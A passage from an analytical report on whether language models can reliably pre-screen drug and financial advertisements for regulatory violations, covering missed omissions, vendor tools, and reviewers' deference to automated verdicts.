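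More legal text did not reliably improve the verdicts. GPT-5 nano recognised 87 percent of the undisclosed advertisements when it had only the names of the codes, 79 percent with the full text and 76 percent with the explanations added. Gemini's results hardly changed. Epstein found that the right clause removes most errors, but his questions depended on details that a model might not know, such as the age for a vaccine, whereas a model can often recognise an advertisement without knowing the code.

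Two assistants with legal training then examined the explanations for 60 of the posts. They looked for seven kinds of error, and an explanation could contain several.

| Error in the explanation | Share of 420 assessments |
|---|---|
| No legal citation | 28.6% |
| Unclear citation | 20.7% |
| Wrong interpretation of the cited rule | 8.6% |
| Misjudged clue, such as mistaking a friend's account for an advertiser | 7.4% |
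| Invented legal content | 2.6% |
| Invented content in the post | 2.4% |
| Reasoning that contradicts the verdict | 0.2% |

Most of the missing citations came from models that had only the names of the codes, so supplying the text largely solved the problem. The percentages are rough because the assistants' agreement, corrected for chance, was low. A senior legal scholar also read four explanations and compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". The models cited the article that defines advertising but did not work through its conditions, and they also cited irrelevant articles.

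The models could reach the right verdict without applying the advertising code, because advertisements have features that ordinary posts usually lack. About 91 percent of the disclosed advertisements and 94 percent of the undisclosed ones mentioned another account, compared with 13 percent of the ordinary posts. Based on those figures, a rule that flagged every post with a mention would have an F1 score of about 0.92, nearly as good as the best model's. The study doesn't show that the models relied on mentions.

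When a model flags a promotion for the wrong reason, the actual violation can go uncorrected. Suppose a model flags the half-corrected Ostrivane page because its headline, "Get your mornings back", sounds exaggerated. A test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success, since the page does break the rules. The marketing team then changes the headline, the reviewer sees that someone has dealt with the objection, and the page goes out still without mentioning methotrexate.

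Better-written reasons could make this harder to notice. The assistants rated GPT-5 nano's reasons 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness when the model had the full text of the codes and explanations, up from 3.3 when it had only the codes' names. But with the fuller material, it detected 76 percent of undisclosed advertisements, down from 87 percent. Purpura and colleagues measured how closely the wording of their models' reasons matched the larger model's explanations, but did not check whether the reasons were sound. Even the best model's wording had little overlap. Rewarding that overlap in training improved the verdicts, and did so more than rewarding both overlap and correct verdicts, perhaps because an explanation contains more information than a single "True" or "False".

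### Leading models and real promotions

No public test from 2026 appears to give leading models real drug or investment promotions and compare their verdicts with a regulator's. Epstein tested recent models, but on written questions. Zheng et al. and Gui et al. used real posts, but with older or smaller models. They also tested whether models could tell if a post was an advertisement, which is easier to define than whether an advertisement misleads.

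The closest thing to a test on enforcement letters is an anecdote from a talk by Cober, of the consultancy ProPharma, which RAPS reported in March 2026. Cober had used ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate an FDA warning letter and found that they struggled with its nuances, such as underlined text. He was more positive about using AI to summarise trends across 84 recent letters. His account doesn't show whether either model would have objected to the promotion that prompted the warning letter.

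Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) had language models assess nearly 6,000 alcohol advertisements from early 2025 against a whole section of its code. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the ASA also gave the models examples from past rulings and principles that its experts use. Human experts then reviewed the advertisements that the models had flagged, so they could find advertisements flagged by mistake but not breaches the models had missed.

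### What firms can buy

Veeva sells PromoMats, software that drug companies use to manage medical, legal and regulatory review. Its Quick Check Agent uses a language model to examine a draft before the human reviewers receive it. According to the pharmaphorum article, Moderna was the first company to use Veeva's pre-review agents.

Veeva's help page describes a list of checks that customers cannot edit or extend. They cover spelling, grammar, risky phrases, boxed warnings, safety information, privacy and unsubscribe links, and accessibility. On the Ostrivane page, the phrase check might flag "relief from week two". The safety check compares the draft with a linked document of approved safety statements, so it should flag the missing "life-threatening". The boxed-warning check would look for the warning and assess its format and location, but not its wording. No check compares the patients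 the draft addresses with the approved use, which is how a reviewer would notice the missing methotrexate.

The tool does not accept documents with audio or video, so it cannot check finished television advertisements, the main target of FDA's 2025 letters to manufacturers. According to the help page, the phrase check also doesn't flag promotional language in patient testimonials, so even a printed version of Siobhan's story about Turalio might pass it.

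Veeva's *Delivering the Fastest Path to Approved Content with AI* (2025), a features brief, describes a phrase check that sorts its findings into categories and suggests new wording. According to Veeva's current help page, the check makes neutral observations without advice or regulatory categories, so the reviewer decides whether a phrase is a violation. If the language model returns an invalid answer, the tool displays an error instead of a pass, which is safer than how the Capital One study handled malfunctions.

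Veeva, the vendor, estimates in a white paper that AI could cut review times by up to 75 percent, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation. The white paper, the brief and the help page all omit the share of violations the tool catches and the share of compliant drafts it flags.

Other companies sell or use similar tools. Holah, at IQVIA, lists tasks for AI agents, including checking drafts against approved claims and source documents. Fierce Pharma's *Real Chemistry debuts AI tool to stay on top of FDA's torrent* describes an advertising agency that uses AI to learn from the FDA's letters.

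A tool's results also depend on how the firm sets it up and uses it. According to Veeva's help page, a wrong entry in a draft's audience field can make the safety check treat few or no statements as relevant. Users can select "Learn Term" to stop the tool from flagging a phrase again in drafts for the same brand and country, so one mistaken click can affect many later promotions. By default, the software doesn't save the issues it detects to the document, and Veeva says the outcomes "are not audited, and are not reportable". A firm that later investigates a false pass may therefore have no record of whether the tool flagged the problem.

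## Why are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

A reviewer can catch a false claim on the Ostrivane page, such as "relief from week two", by comparing it with a source. But no phrase on the page points to the missing methotrexate, so the reviewer has to know about it or find it in the label, and then decide whether leaving it out would mislead readers.

Deciding whether an omission matters is often harder than finding it, because a promotion is allowed to leave out most of the label. If the label contained 60 facts and the page stated five, 55 would be missing and perhaps three would matter. A reviewer who reported all 55 would be no help, because those three would be buried among the other 52.

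Omissions are harder to catch partly because a reviewer must think of a missing item before checking for it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally, using a reviewer who can always tell whether a given item belongs on a list. This reviewer can find every wrong entry by checking the entries one at a time, but can't be sure the list is complete without going through every possible item or knowing how many there should be. The argument applies to people as well as models. A label makes the search easier by limiting what could be missing, but it doesn't show which omissions matter.

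### Three kinds of omission

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions in a sample of 1,000 English and Chinese news articles by subject, such as omissions that play down a risk or leave out a comparison. For promotional review, sorting omissions by what a reviewer has to do to find them is more useful.

In a plain omission, a required item is absent. According to Covington, Facebook videos for the lymphoma drug Adcetris left out the warning that patients must not take it with bleomycin, another cancer drug, because the combination can harm their lungs. The label lists this as a contraindication, so a reviewer with a checklist would know to look for it.

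In a hidden omission, the promotion includes the fact but presents it so weakly that readers may miss or underrate it. In a letter about Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal symptoms, the FDA objected that visitors to the homepage had to click a header to see any risk information. Advertisements for the prostate cancer drug Nubeqa warned of heart disease but did not say it could be fatal.

A triggered omission leaves out a fact that something else in the same piece makes necessary. Emails to doctors presented Sucraid as an enzyme replacement for congenital sucrase-isomaltase deficiency, a disorder named after two digestive enzymes. Covington reports that FDA objected because the emails did not explain that Sucraid doesn't replace isomaltase, so patients may still have symptoms. An email about a new pack size might not have needed that explanation.

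### The Alymsys brochure

Amneal's patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys contained all three kinds. FDA went through the brochure almost page by page in its letter of 31 March 2026.

The brochure's first two pages left out the patient groups and accompanying chemotherapy. This was at least partly a hidden omission, because the brochure gave the full approved uses for four cancers in small, plain type in its safety information at the back. A limitation on the drug's use in colorectal cancer appeared on page four, away from the first mention of that cancer.

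Page four also stated that patients would receive Alymsys by infusion, so it needed a warning that infusions can cause reactions such as wheezing, chest pain and dangerously high blood pressure, and that doctors may have to slow or stop the treatment. Page five included an instruction for patients to tell their doctor if they were pregnant or planning a pregnancy, but it left out that the drug can harm a fetus and that women should use contraception until six months after the last dose.

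The brochure also omitted the instruction that doctors should withhold the drug for at least 28 days before a planned operation, though it mentioned problems with surgery and wound healing. The safety information gave only the headings of the label's warnings, so a reviewer using a checklist with one line for each warning could have passed the brochure.

A brochure for a drug containing bevacizumab assured patients that "most side effects will resolve over time". In trials, however, between 8 and 22 percent of patients had stopped taking bevacizumab because of adverse reactions. A reviewer could have caught the false statement by opening the reference cited for it, which was a general article on targeted cancer therapy.

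| Problem | Checklist of required items | Comparison with the full label | Asking what a patient would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the 28-day gap before surgery (plain) | Found if the list includes it | Found, along with many harmless absences | Probably missed |
| Accompanying chemotherapy only in small type (hidden) | Passed | Passed, because the fact is present | Found |
| No warning of infusion reactions (triggered) | Found if a rule links infusions to their risks | Found, along with many harmless absences | Possibly found |
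| "Most side effects will resolve" (false statement) | Found if the list includes checking references | Found | Found if the reviewer also has the label |

FDA later wrote that Amneal appeared to have addressed the violations.

Hidden and triggered omissions are the hardest to catch with a rule-by-rule check. To catch the triggered ones, someone has to write a conditional rule for each combination of claim and missing fact, and no rule library will cover them all.

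The model can also miss a plain omission if it never receives the relevant rule. The Capital One system, which selects rules by their similarity to the draft, misses about 11 percent of the relevant ones on average. This method may work especially badly for omissions. A draft that mentions a waived account fee resembles the rule on disclosing fees. If the marketing team deletes the mention, the draft resembles the rule less, and the system becomes less likely to retrieve the rule that the draft now breaks. Purpura and colleagues did not test for this. A firm could avoid the problem by assigning rules to products, so that the model checks every draft about a deposit account against the fee rule, whatever the draft's wording.

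### Experiments on missing information

In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its content removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 tests used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 49 percent. A simple program could have found every missing line. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging because a misleading advertisement may lack only one fact.

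Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted into poems, and scored about 99.5 percent. The same models scored between 30 and 74 percent at finding lines missing from poems. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The models are also well over a year old, and current ones may do much better. Even a perfect score would prove little about promotional review, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, because the test gives the model the original text along with a copy that has exact lines removed.

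*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to promotional review. A model read the transcript of a medical consultation, then judged whether a clinical note recorded it properly. The researchers, who work for the evaluation company Composo, began with notes they had repaired and checked against the transcripts. They made flawed copies, removing one fact in 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They then tested eight versions of a reviewer, which all used the same GPT model but differed in instructions, answer format and number of attempts.

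For added or altered facts, the reviewers rated the flawed copy below the original in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. For removed facts, the range was 50 to 63 percent, and guessing would give 50. Results were worse when reviewers had only one version to read, as they would in practice. Among the reviewers that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5 percent of the complete ones. Two reviewers that answered yes or no flagged over 40 percent of the incomplete notes, but also about a third of the complete ones. A Gemini model did better, finding about 20 percent of omissions while wrongly flagging no more than 4 percent of complete notes, but it too was much better at finding added and altered facts.

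Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when models reviewed answer keys, lists of the correct answers to a question. They added two wrong entries to some keys and removed two correct entries from others. A small Qwen model caught 71 percent of the wrong entries but recovered only 10 percent of the missing ones. A model ten times larger recovered 38 percent, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that needed none.

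GPT-5.1 appeared to do much better. On keys where a mechanical rule decided which of 15 words belonged, it caught 94 percent of the wrong entries and 64 percent of the missing ones. But it also suggested additions to 54 percent of the complete keys, so the researchers could not separate its ability to detect omissions from its tendency to suggest additions. A vendor that reported only the 64 percent would greatly overstate its tool's usefulness.

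Half-truths resemble misleading advertisements because the reader gets accurate information but draws the wrong conclusion. For *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues collected 6,000 factually correct news previews, each with a headline and a picture. Half of them misled readers by leaving out context from the article. The researchers tested models on 1,000 previews, along with the full articles. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model found 42 percent of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. The version that reasons before answering found 71 percent but wrongly flagged 32 percent. Both versions of the largest Qwen model found 76 percent, but the reasoning version wrongly flagged 19 percent, compared with 4 percent for the version without reasoning.

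These previews were probably easier than borderline advertisements because the researchers kept only those that two other models labeled the same way. Human annotators then confirmed more than 94 percent of the labels.

### Why models miss what is missing

Fu and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the parts of a text to each other. A deleted line has no position in the text, so the model can't relate it to anything. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each deletion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67 to 83 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62 percent. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where lines are missing and how many, which would help a person too.

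There is better evidence that the form of the question matters. Fox and colleagues point out that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. When they supplied a list of facts from the transcript but still asked for one overall score, the share of omission pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 57 to 63 percent. More reasoning without the list raised it to 67 percent. A similar list with a separate verdict of present or absent for each fact raised it to 79 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the open question with a closed question about each fact. The researchers had built their test by listing facts in much the same way, which could have favoured this method, but a cruder version of the method with independently written prompts did about as well.

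A model may also miss omissions because its instructions discourage it from reporting them. The reviewer Composo already used for its customers had a line in its instructions saying that omissions were not errors. Detection of omissions fell from 16 to 13 percent after the line was deleted. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 26 percent, while false flags stayed at 12 percent.

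Scoring rules can also make omissions harder to catch. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used two models to score AI answers to medical questions for harmful omissions. One followed a detailed protocol modelled on a physician's chart review, and the other used a simpler rubric. Of 551 answers that the first model scored as harmful omissions, the second gave 477 a harm score of zero. Physicians who applied the simpler rubric to a sample agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better model would not have solved the problem. Gringras attributes the difference to the simpler rubric's leniency toward refusals that referred the user elsewhere for help. A drug company's checklist would have the same weakness if it accepted "see full prescribing information" in place of the risks themselves.

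The logical argument from Chen and colleagues applies to human reviewers as well as models, so it cannot fully explain why models have more trouble with omissions than with errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and a similar share of the planted errors. This is only one study of a different task, but it suggests that people, though they miss many problems of both kinds, may not find omissions harder to catch than errors.

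### What the remedies cost

Both experiments with realistic documents also tested remedies. The table gives the share of omissions that each method found and the share of sound documents that it wrongly flagged. The rates for notes can't be compared with those for previews because the tasks differ.

| Method | Omissions found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes: one open question, scored | 8.3% | 6.5% |
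| Clinical notes: flag any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Clinical notes: also flag missing facts of secondary importance | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| Clinical notes: check about 62 unfiltered facts and flag any gap | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Clinical notes: one prompt to list the facts and check each | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| News previews: train the model on verdicts only | 75% | 7% |
| News previews: also train it on what readers would conclude | 88% | 16% |

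The rule that flags only missing critical facts resembles a checklist of required items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 promotions lack a fact they need. At the rates for clinical notes, this rule would find 25 of them and wrongly flag 24 compliant promotions. A rule that also flags missing facts of secondary importance is closer to a comparison with the full label. It would find 59 of the 100 but wrongly flag 321 compliant promotions.

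A drug company might do better than this. All promotions for a drug share one label, so an expert can list the critical facts once and correct the list, whereas for consultations the model has to work them out afresh from each new transcript. But someone has to maintain the list, and one copied from the company's standard safety text would have the same gaps as that text. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(In)Box Full of Letters*, by lawyers who sit in on promotional reviews, reports that companies are reluctant to revise this text unless the label changes, and that its original author may have left years ago.

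The single prompt found more omissions than the checklist-like rule and cost about 5 cents a note rather than 45. But it gave only a score, so a person would have to search the note for the problem. The more expensive method identified the missing fact and quoted the transcript.

Both methods missed nearly all the hidden omissions. In 57 of the test notes, Fox and colleagues had removed a fact from its main place but left a restatement elsewhere, nearly always under a different heading. The rule for critical facts flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who reads the whole note may still find the fact, so missing these omissions may do less harm in a clinic. In advertising, however, the FDA treats a similar arrangement as a violation. Arnall Golden Gregory often hears review committees defend a shortened description of a drug's use by saying that the full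 one is in the safety information below. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. For a promotion, that would mean checking whether the limits on a drug's use appear next to the claim that needs them, in comparable type.

Checking for missing facts also does little to catch false ones, because an invented claim doesn't remove anything from the list. The method that checked each fact correctly ranked only 66 percent of the pairs with added or altered facts, compared with 94 percent for the best ordinary reviewer. A firm would need a separate check for false statements.

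The false-flag rates may not carry over to real documents either. When the researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, false flags rose from 2.7 to 22.4 percent for the rule and from 6.2 to 44.2 percent for the single prompt. Some of those flags may have been right, since a note counted as sound if an earlier audit had found no fault in it. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt found 32 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. A firm would likewise have to set the threshold using its own promotions.

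The most promising way to catch hidden omissions is to ask what a reader would wrongly conclude, because small type that readers overlook doesn't change their conclusion. Li and colleagues had a model describe what a reader would understand from an article's preview alone and from the whole article, then trained a small Qwen model to use the difference. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised detection from 75 to 88 percent, but it also raised false flags from 7 to 16 percent. Another version that used the same descriptions detected 80 percent with 6 percent false flags in a single pass, but only 57 percent when it worked in stages. The benefit evidently depends on how the system incorporates the question.

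The method also needs the source document. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models could often predict how readers would interpret a message without the evidence behind it. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when that depended on something left out. A model with only the Alymsys brochure might correctly predict that patients would expect to take the drug on its own, but it would need the label to identify this as a mistake.

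A firm that combined this question with a checklist of critical facts would cover more kinds of omission, but it would also get the false flags from both. If the false-flag rates of 16 and 2.7 percent held for promotions and the errors were independent, the firm would unnecessarily send about 18 percent of compliant promotions back to a person.

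## Does a second reviewer catch what the model misses?

In the earlier example, an automated reviewer passed 820 of 1,000 promotions, and 10 of those 820 broke the rules. A second reviewer who reads the 820 can still catch the 10. In most firms, that person has already seen the model's report, which may help them find problems but may also make them check less carefully. Deference, which researchers usually call automation bias, means accepting the automated verdict without checking enough to find its errors. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people either to act on wrong advice or to miss problems that the tool did not flag.

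### Why people miss the same problems

A model's flags affect where people look. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anoki reviews AI-generated video advertisements for online shops. Models check each 15-second advertisement for problems, such as a product that doesn't match its catalogue photos. Reviewers then accept or reject each finding and add their own. When the model had flagged a product problem, reviewers who saw the same scene mostly agreed, and only 30 of 260 such problems were supported by just one reviewer. Of the 29 product problems that reviewers reported when the model had flagged nothing, 26 were supported by just one reviewer. Some of those 26 may be mistakes, but this suggests that a lone reviewer would miss many of the problems that the model missed.

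People also treat a clean report as evidence that a promotion is compliant, and they are partly right. In the example, 10 percent of all promotions break the rules, compared with 1.2 percent of those the model passed, so it makes sense to spend less time on the ones it passed.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a checker should spend on a draft. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a checker needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. After V minutes, the chance of still not having found it is e^(−V/κ). Repairing an error takes R minutes, and missing one adds c minutes of work later. The expected total time is lowest when the checker spends V = κ ln(q/q₀) minutes, where q₀ = κ/(c − R). The share of drafts that go out with an error is then q₀, for any q above q₀. A better model therefore saves time but does not reduce that share until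 its own error rate falls below q₀, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

Lijo's illustrative values are 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 lost to a miss, so q₀ is 0.85 percent. With those values, a person reviewing the 1,000 promotions without a model would spend about 12 minutes on each and miss eight or nine violations. With the model's report, they would spend about 20 minutes on each flagged promotion and less than two on each of the others. Total review time would fall from about 206 hours to 86, and they would still miss eight or nine violations. If the reviewer believed the promotions the model passed contained a tenth as many violations as they do, they would not check those promotions, and all 10 violations in them would be published.

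Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and a flag that points to the right sentence would shorten their search. But the example shows that a pre-screen may reduce the hours spent on review without reducing the number of violations a firm publishes.

People are also poor judges of how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread it. A clean compliance report could similarly reassure a promotional reviewer.

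Reviewers may speed up over a session too. One of Anoki's reviewers went through 60 advertisements with the model's findings hidden. The median review time fell from 4.4 minutes for the first 20 to 1.5 minutes for the last 20, and the share of scenes that this reviewer marked as showing the product wrongly fell from 25 to 12 percent. When the same person reviewed the same advertisements with the findings on screen, that share showed no such decline. Flags may therefore help a tired reviewer stay alert, but not on a promotion where the model flags nothing. The analysis covered only this one reviewer, and the researchers call it exploratory.

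### Rare violations

A good pre-screen also makes violations rarer among the ads it passes, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the first experiment on this by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

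Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable change in people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that journals have favoured striking results and that the true effect is somewhat weaker.

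Feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report a target, probably because they kept learning that there was nothing to find. But in some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they became more willing to report targets as targets became rarer. Promotional review is more like sorting than searching an image, so rare violations could make reviewers either less or more willing to flag. However, reviewers hear about their false flags far more often than their false passes, which would plausibly make them more inclined to pass material.

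Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 percent of them. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than one student, because a majority is even more likely to be wrong when each member is wrong more than half the time. If each of three people independently catches 49 percent of violations, their majority catches 48.5 percent. Promotional review committees usually need everyone's approval, so one reviewer can stop a draft, but only if that reviewer notices the problem.

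### Professionals with wrong advice

The best experiments on deference come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

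The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

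In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been the more plausible ones. The result still matters for promotional review, where models increasingly attach a reference or a passage from the label to each verdict. A citation makes a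 verdict easier to check, but a reviewer may check no further once the passage looks relevant.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent and very experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller gap in education. When an AI label was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for lay people.

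In the medical experiments, the wrong advice usually named a wrong answer, whereas a model that wrongly passes an advertisement leaves the problem unmentioned. The researchers also made the advice wrong unusually often, in half of the cases in Pakistan and 30 percent of the later mammograms. Such frequent errors could do more harm than rarer ones, but they also give people more chances to notice that the aid is unreliable.

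Anoki's review is closer, because its reviewers judge real advertisements from a list of flags and check, among other things, whether the script makes claims that the product listing doesn't support. On 60 advertisements, reviewers who saw the model's findings marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes, while two reviewers who worked without them averaged 26 percent. The findings may have helped reviewers see real defects, or reviewers may have accepted false flags. They accepted 75 percent of the model's product findings, but only 46 percent of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the flags. The reviewed advertisements probably contained more defects than that set, and Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the acceptance was due to excessive trust.

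However, the reviewers did not always defer to the model. They rejected 153 of the 187 lines it had flagged for mispronunciation. In 60 of the 88 reviews where someone marked a script problem, the model had passed the script. The software probably helped by making reviewers answer the script question every time, even when the model had raised nothing.

Anoki's reviewers mostly look for visual defects and don't apply advertising law. There appears to be no published experiment in which the people who approve drug or securities promotions received wrong advice from a model.

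### Where assistance has helped

People also make many mistakes without a model, so the risk of reviewers deferring to one has to be weighed against what they miss on their own. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles thousands of requests a year for default judgments, in which a debt collector wins because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 92 requests and found six with defects that should have blocked the judgment, none of which the court had rejected.

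The researchers then built a system that uses GPT-4.1 to check each requirement and quotes the passages behind its recommendation. In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those who had the system were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and worked 26 percent faster. Their task resembles promotional review more closely than diagnosis does, because they compared documents with a list of rules and many of the defects were omissions, such as missing evidence of who owned the debt.

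Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall figures imply that, for the five requirements with any defects, the unaided students wrongly rejected about 128 items and missed 22 of 89 defects, while the assisted students wrongly rejected about 70 and missed 14. Six of the eight extra defects the assisted students caught concerned a single requirement, that the amount requested must match the original complaint. Both groups caught three of the six defects in the chain of ownership. The assisted students followed some of the system's wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. They had up to 10 minutes per case and 80 minutes of training, so staff with four minutes per case might rely on the system more.

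When a model is rarely wrong, deferring to it does little total harm, even if people defer often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy got worse with AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264. Twelve observations, or about one for every 10 wrong predictions, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This suggests the pathologists also resisted most of the model's errors.

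Adding a person doesn't always improve on the model alone, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. But physicians and AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone. A firm may still have good reasons to keep a human reviewer, but it can't assume the reviewer will correct the model's mistakes.

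### Reducing deference

The best-known remedy is to have people judge before they see the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model disagreed. The method may work better against false passes. A reviewer who has already noted the missing methotrexate on the Ostrivane page has little reason to delete the note just because the model's report doesn't mention it. But every promotion then needs a full human review, which takes up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

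Another approach is to show the reviewer only the material behind the model's verdict, without the verdict itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that were difficult for a model. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 lay people were asked to report illegal social media posts and choose the German law each post broke. Some saw one recommended law with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws.

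| Task and form of help | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims: no help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Checking claims: evidence without a verdict | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Illegal posts: one recommendation with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Illegal posts: arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Both methods gave people most of the benefit of a correct model and protected them from a wrong one. The arguments made reviews slower, with a median of about 236 seconds per post compared with 204 for the single recommendation. The wrong answers that did the most harm were laws close to the right one, which is discouraging for promotional review, where the difficult cases are usually near misses. Neither method has an obvious extension to omissions, because a model that hasn't detected a missing fact can't show evidence about it.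 It could still show the reviewer the label's limits on use next to every draft, even when it has found no problem.

Breaking the review into smaller questions is less promising. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who answered parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers showed no sign of over-reliance. But on questions the model got right, they scored about 25 points lower than people who saw its top two answers, and apparently lower than people with no help.

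There is little evidence that requiring written reasons helps. Sekwenz and colleagues required an explanation from every participant, and 54 percent of those given a single wrong recommendation still chose the wrong law. Because everyone had to write reasons, the experiment can't show whether accuracy would have been even lower without that requirement. The explanations were about equally good with and without AI help, which suggests that a firm can't tell from reading them whether a reviewer deferred to the AI.

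Showing the model's uncertainty can only help if the model is less certain when it is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong answer, their average confidence was about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1, respectively. A reviewer who used these scores to decide what to check would have skipped some of those errors.

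The evidence on rarity is better. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20 percent of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Participants also received feedback on some images with known answers. When cancerous cells made up half of these feedback images instead of 20 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled ones but raised more false alarms. A firm could copy this by giving its reviewers regular practice on promotions, half of which break the rules, or by planting violations in the queue.

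The experiment also compared yes-or-no answers with estimates of how likely each cell was to be cancerous. With the rarer feedback, groups of nine people who answered yes or no missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. Groups that gave estimates missed about 9 percent, with about 3 percent false alarms, after the researchers corrected for people's tendency to guess too low. Few firms have nine reviewers for each promotion, but they could easily ask the usual two or three how likely a violation is, instead of whether they approve.

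None of these experiments tested rotating duties. The Anoki reviewer whose marking declined over 60 advertisements gives some reason to try shorter sessions, but one person's results can't show how long they should be.

### A second model

A firm could instead have another model repeat the review, which is cheaper and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of violations and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). But if they miss exactly the same violations, adding the second model still leaves 10 percent undetected.

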